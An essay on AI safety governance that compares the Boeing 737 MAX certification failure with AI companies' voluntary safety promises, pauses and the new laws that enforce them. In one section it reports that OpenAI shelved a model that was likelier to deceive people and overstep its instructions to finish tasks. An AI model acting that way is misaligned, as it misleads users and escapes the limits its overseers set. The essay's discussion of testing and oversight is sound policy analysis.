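A disaster makes prevention popular for a while. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked different questions, and some repairs had been finished by then, so these figures exaggerate the change. But Healy and Malhotra also describe an earlier case. After Hurricane Betsy struck the city in 1965, the federal government began a levee project due for completion in 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and the project was still unfinished when Katrina struck.

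Governments may be able to make prevention more visible. In the late 1990s, a US federal programme called Project Impact gave selected communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere. The government had not chosen the communities at random, so other differences between the counties may explain the gap. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was credited with limiting the damage from that earthquake.

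Another weakness of safety rules is that the people they protect seldom know they are being protected, while the companies that must follow the rules know how much compliance costs. After ten years without an accident, a company can cite its record as a reason to relax the rules.

### How Boeing came to certify the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long lacked the staff to check every part of every aircraft. For decades it let some employees of manufacturers approve designs on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint many of these employees itself, and they reported to its engineers. It created a new system in 2005 and extended it to Boeing in 2009. Under that system, Boeing chose and managed the employees who approved its designs for the FAA.

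Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilot. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA at first let Boeing approve 28 of the project's 87 certification plans, and that by November 2016 Boeing could approve 79 of 91.

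That year Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, letting it move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. One faulty sensor could set it off. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds, but the House transportation committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this. Key FAA staff did not know how powerful MCAS had become, and the agency let Boeing leave it out of the pilots' manual.

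The committee also obtained an internal survey of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. In it, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

By October 2018, American passenger airlines had gone more than nine years without a major crash. Early that month, a new law pushed the FAA to delegate more of its work. On 29 October, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people.

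Congress then changed direction, passing a law in December 2020 that required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and prohibited companies from pressuring them. In 2019, the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing issue some of them again, on alternate weeks.

Delegation was only one cause of the crashes. Flying had become very safe under earlier forms of delegation, and a government engineer given the same incomplete information might have approved MCAS too. But the people applying the main safety requirements had become less independent while the requirements stayed in force, so a legislator who looked only at the rules would have missed the change.

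### OpenAI's promise of computing power

AI companies made many of their safety promises before any law required them. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team that aimed to find, within four years, a way to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. Both team leaders left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team.

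Later that month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that, according to people familiar with the team's work, OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing 20%. They also described confusion about whether the team should get the whole amount each year or have it spread over four years.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have mattered less over time because it covered only the computing power secured by July 2023. If the company's total had tripled every year, the promised amount would have been 2.2% of it after two years. A pledge is easier to enforce if it specifies a share of current resources, sets a delivery date and names someone outside the company to check it.

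### How well companies keep voluntary commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17% on this promise, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

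The study used only public information, and a company may guard its weights well without saying how. A zero therefore means that outsiders cannot tell whether the company has kept its promise, which is still a problem because the pledge was meant to reassure them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025, but several missed the deadline. In the same agreement, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

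### Promises to pause

Two leading companies had already made similar promises of their own, and both later qualified them.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models outgrow its safety procedures | 2026: delay development if it leads the AI race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant |
| OpenAI | 2023: release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and stop developing any rated "critical" | 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

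Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards required at each. TIME reported the new condition for a delay in February 2026. The company said it changed the policy because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

The argument from competition is serious. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter signed by 1,386 AI company employees, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023. A promise that lapses when rivals press ahead gives little protection when people most need it.

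The person who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy defends the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and nobody outside the company could stop it. It had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post accepts that the company had nevertheless given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not follow the Sirens. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

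The post also argues that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, and it welcomes new risk reports and a move toward outside review. An honest weak promise can be better than a strong one that a company will break, but it still commits the company to less. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had come to expect the company to avoid any safety effort that would much interfere with its business plans.

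### Two costly decisions

Later in 2026, both companies took steps that did interfere with their plans. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company gave safety as the reason. OpenAI had planned the release for October, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected the model to be much better at working without human help.

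*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did badly when the company tested its alignment. Compared with its predecessors, it was likelier to deceive people and to overstep its instructions in order to finish a task. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra had already described an alignment evaluation that could block a model even before staff used it internally.

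The decision is good evidence that a failed test can stop a release. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would act on a more distant danger, because the company also had a commercial reason to hold back a model that deceives its users and ignores their instructions. The tests also gave a clear warning, which the company would not get if a dangerous model passed them.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial training of its next model. No failed test or other incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's voluntary actions as first steps toward rules he wants for the whole industry. According to the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay would last at least six weeks, from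 November to January, and give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to safety-related projects.

The six-week delay may do little to slow the technology. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

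Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Lifland expects more from this:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI research accelerates | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait required by law | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

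All these forecasts are highly uncertain. They also estimate only how much later dangerous systems would arrive, whereas Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment. A six-week delay could be worthwhile if it prevented the theft of a powerful model. The delay will be more convincing if training waits until the company has met its higher standard, however long that takes.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. In *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Parekh (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The shares had fallen below their initial price the week before, and investors may have been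 reacting to something else, but they evidently did not think the delay would seriously harm the company.

Both companies did more than their critics had predicted, though they could do less next time. Jackson credits OpenAI for shelving its model, but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether the public gets a dangerous product.

### What binding law adds

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported in September that Anthropic was also letting outsiders examine its safety practices. Amodei compared such monitoring to bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

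Four laws now give some AI safety promises legal force.

| Law | In force | Main duties for the largest developers | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No independent audit required |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | A state office, but no annual independent audit |
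| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Broadly similar to California's | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | The European Commission can evaluate models |

The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls the Illinois law the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers. An auditor can catch a company that has stopped following its own framework, but will find it harder to judge whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe.

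The laws differ far more in their fines than in the duties they impose. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a company with a turnover of $20 billion would gain $100 million by releasing a model a month early. A $1 million fine would not make it wait, even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, which would outweigh the gain if the chance of paying it exceeded one in six. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost a company more than the fine.

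Laws also weaken the argument from competition, because a careful company loses less by waiting if the law makes its rivals wait too. But none of these laws covers every developer in the world, and the EU's excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. That exclusion may apply to some of the work on models that companies keep in-house.

Legislators can weaken a law before it takes effect. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and cut the fines to their present level. Some in Washington also tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, with no federal law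 to replace their rules. Amodei opposed this in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Testing models without regulatory powers

The government set up the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 as an adviser and tester, and said then that it would not be a regulator. Companies have given the institute access to their models by agreement. In late November 2026, its website still described it as a research organisation within a government department.

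A company may be more willing to give voluntary access to its unreleased models if the tester cannot punish it, just as pilots report mistakes more readily to NASA than to the FAA. But the FAA can still ground an unsafe aircraft. If a tester that can only advise finds a dangerous model, the company still decides whether to release it. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If it criticises companies too publicly, they may stop cooperating, but if it keeps quiet, the public may assume that tested models are safe.

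### Can a law require safety work to be effective?

The three American laws mostly govern what a company writes down and whether it does what it wrote. Courts can enforce these duties, but the duties also give companies a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. California also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

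A law can instead make companies pay for the harm they cause. Amodei argues that following AI safety rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz agrees. Liability encourages a company to find precautions that no legislator has thought of. It works less well for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and its developer is worth $500 billion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $5 billion. Spending $20 billion to remove the risk would therefore be a bad investment for the company, even though it would prevent $100 billion of expected harm.

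A duty to take reasonable care falls between these approaches. California's governor vetoed a bill with such a duty, SB 1047, in 2024, and the EU's requirement to assess and reduce systemic risks is similar in spirit. Under such a duty, someone has to decide how much care is enough without proof that a given safeguard will work. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland answers that disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He still supports giving the government this power, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh their profits against public safety.

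A regulator will sometimes block a safe model or approve a dangerous one, but a developer making the decision would face the same uncertainty while profiting from release. A law can at least settle in advance what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The American state laws usually allow a company to release a model in that case, whereas an aircraft manufacturer must first get approval.

Legislators can also require results in tests that a company could fail and could not pass by improving its paperwork. An inspector might hide a fault in a model to see whether the company's staff find it, hire people to try to steal a dummy file of model weights, or time how long the company takes to shut down a misbehaving agent. Passing would not prove that the company could prevent a catastrophe, and a law that treated it as proof would create false assurance.

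Such tests need inspectors who understand the technology and do not depend on the company for their information or their jobs. The FAA had the power to reject the 737 MAX, but too few of its engineers knew what MCAS could do. Legislators are most likely to succeed in funding that expertise soon after an accident, while voters still care. They could fund inspectors for ten years at a time, so cutting the budget during a period without accidents would require a new law and a public vote.
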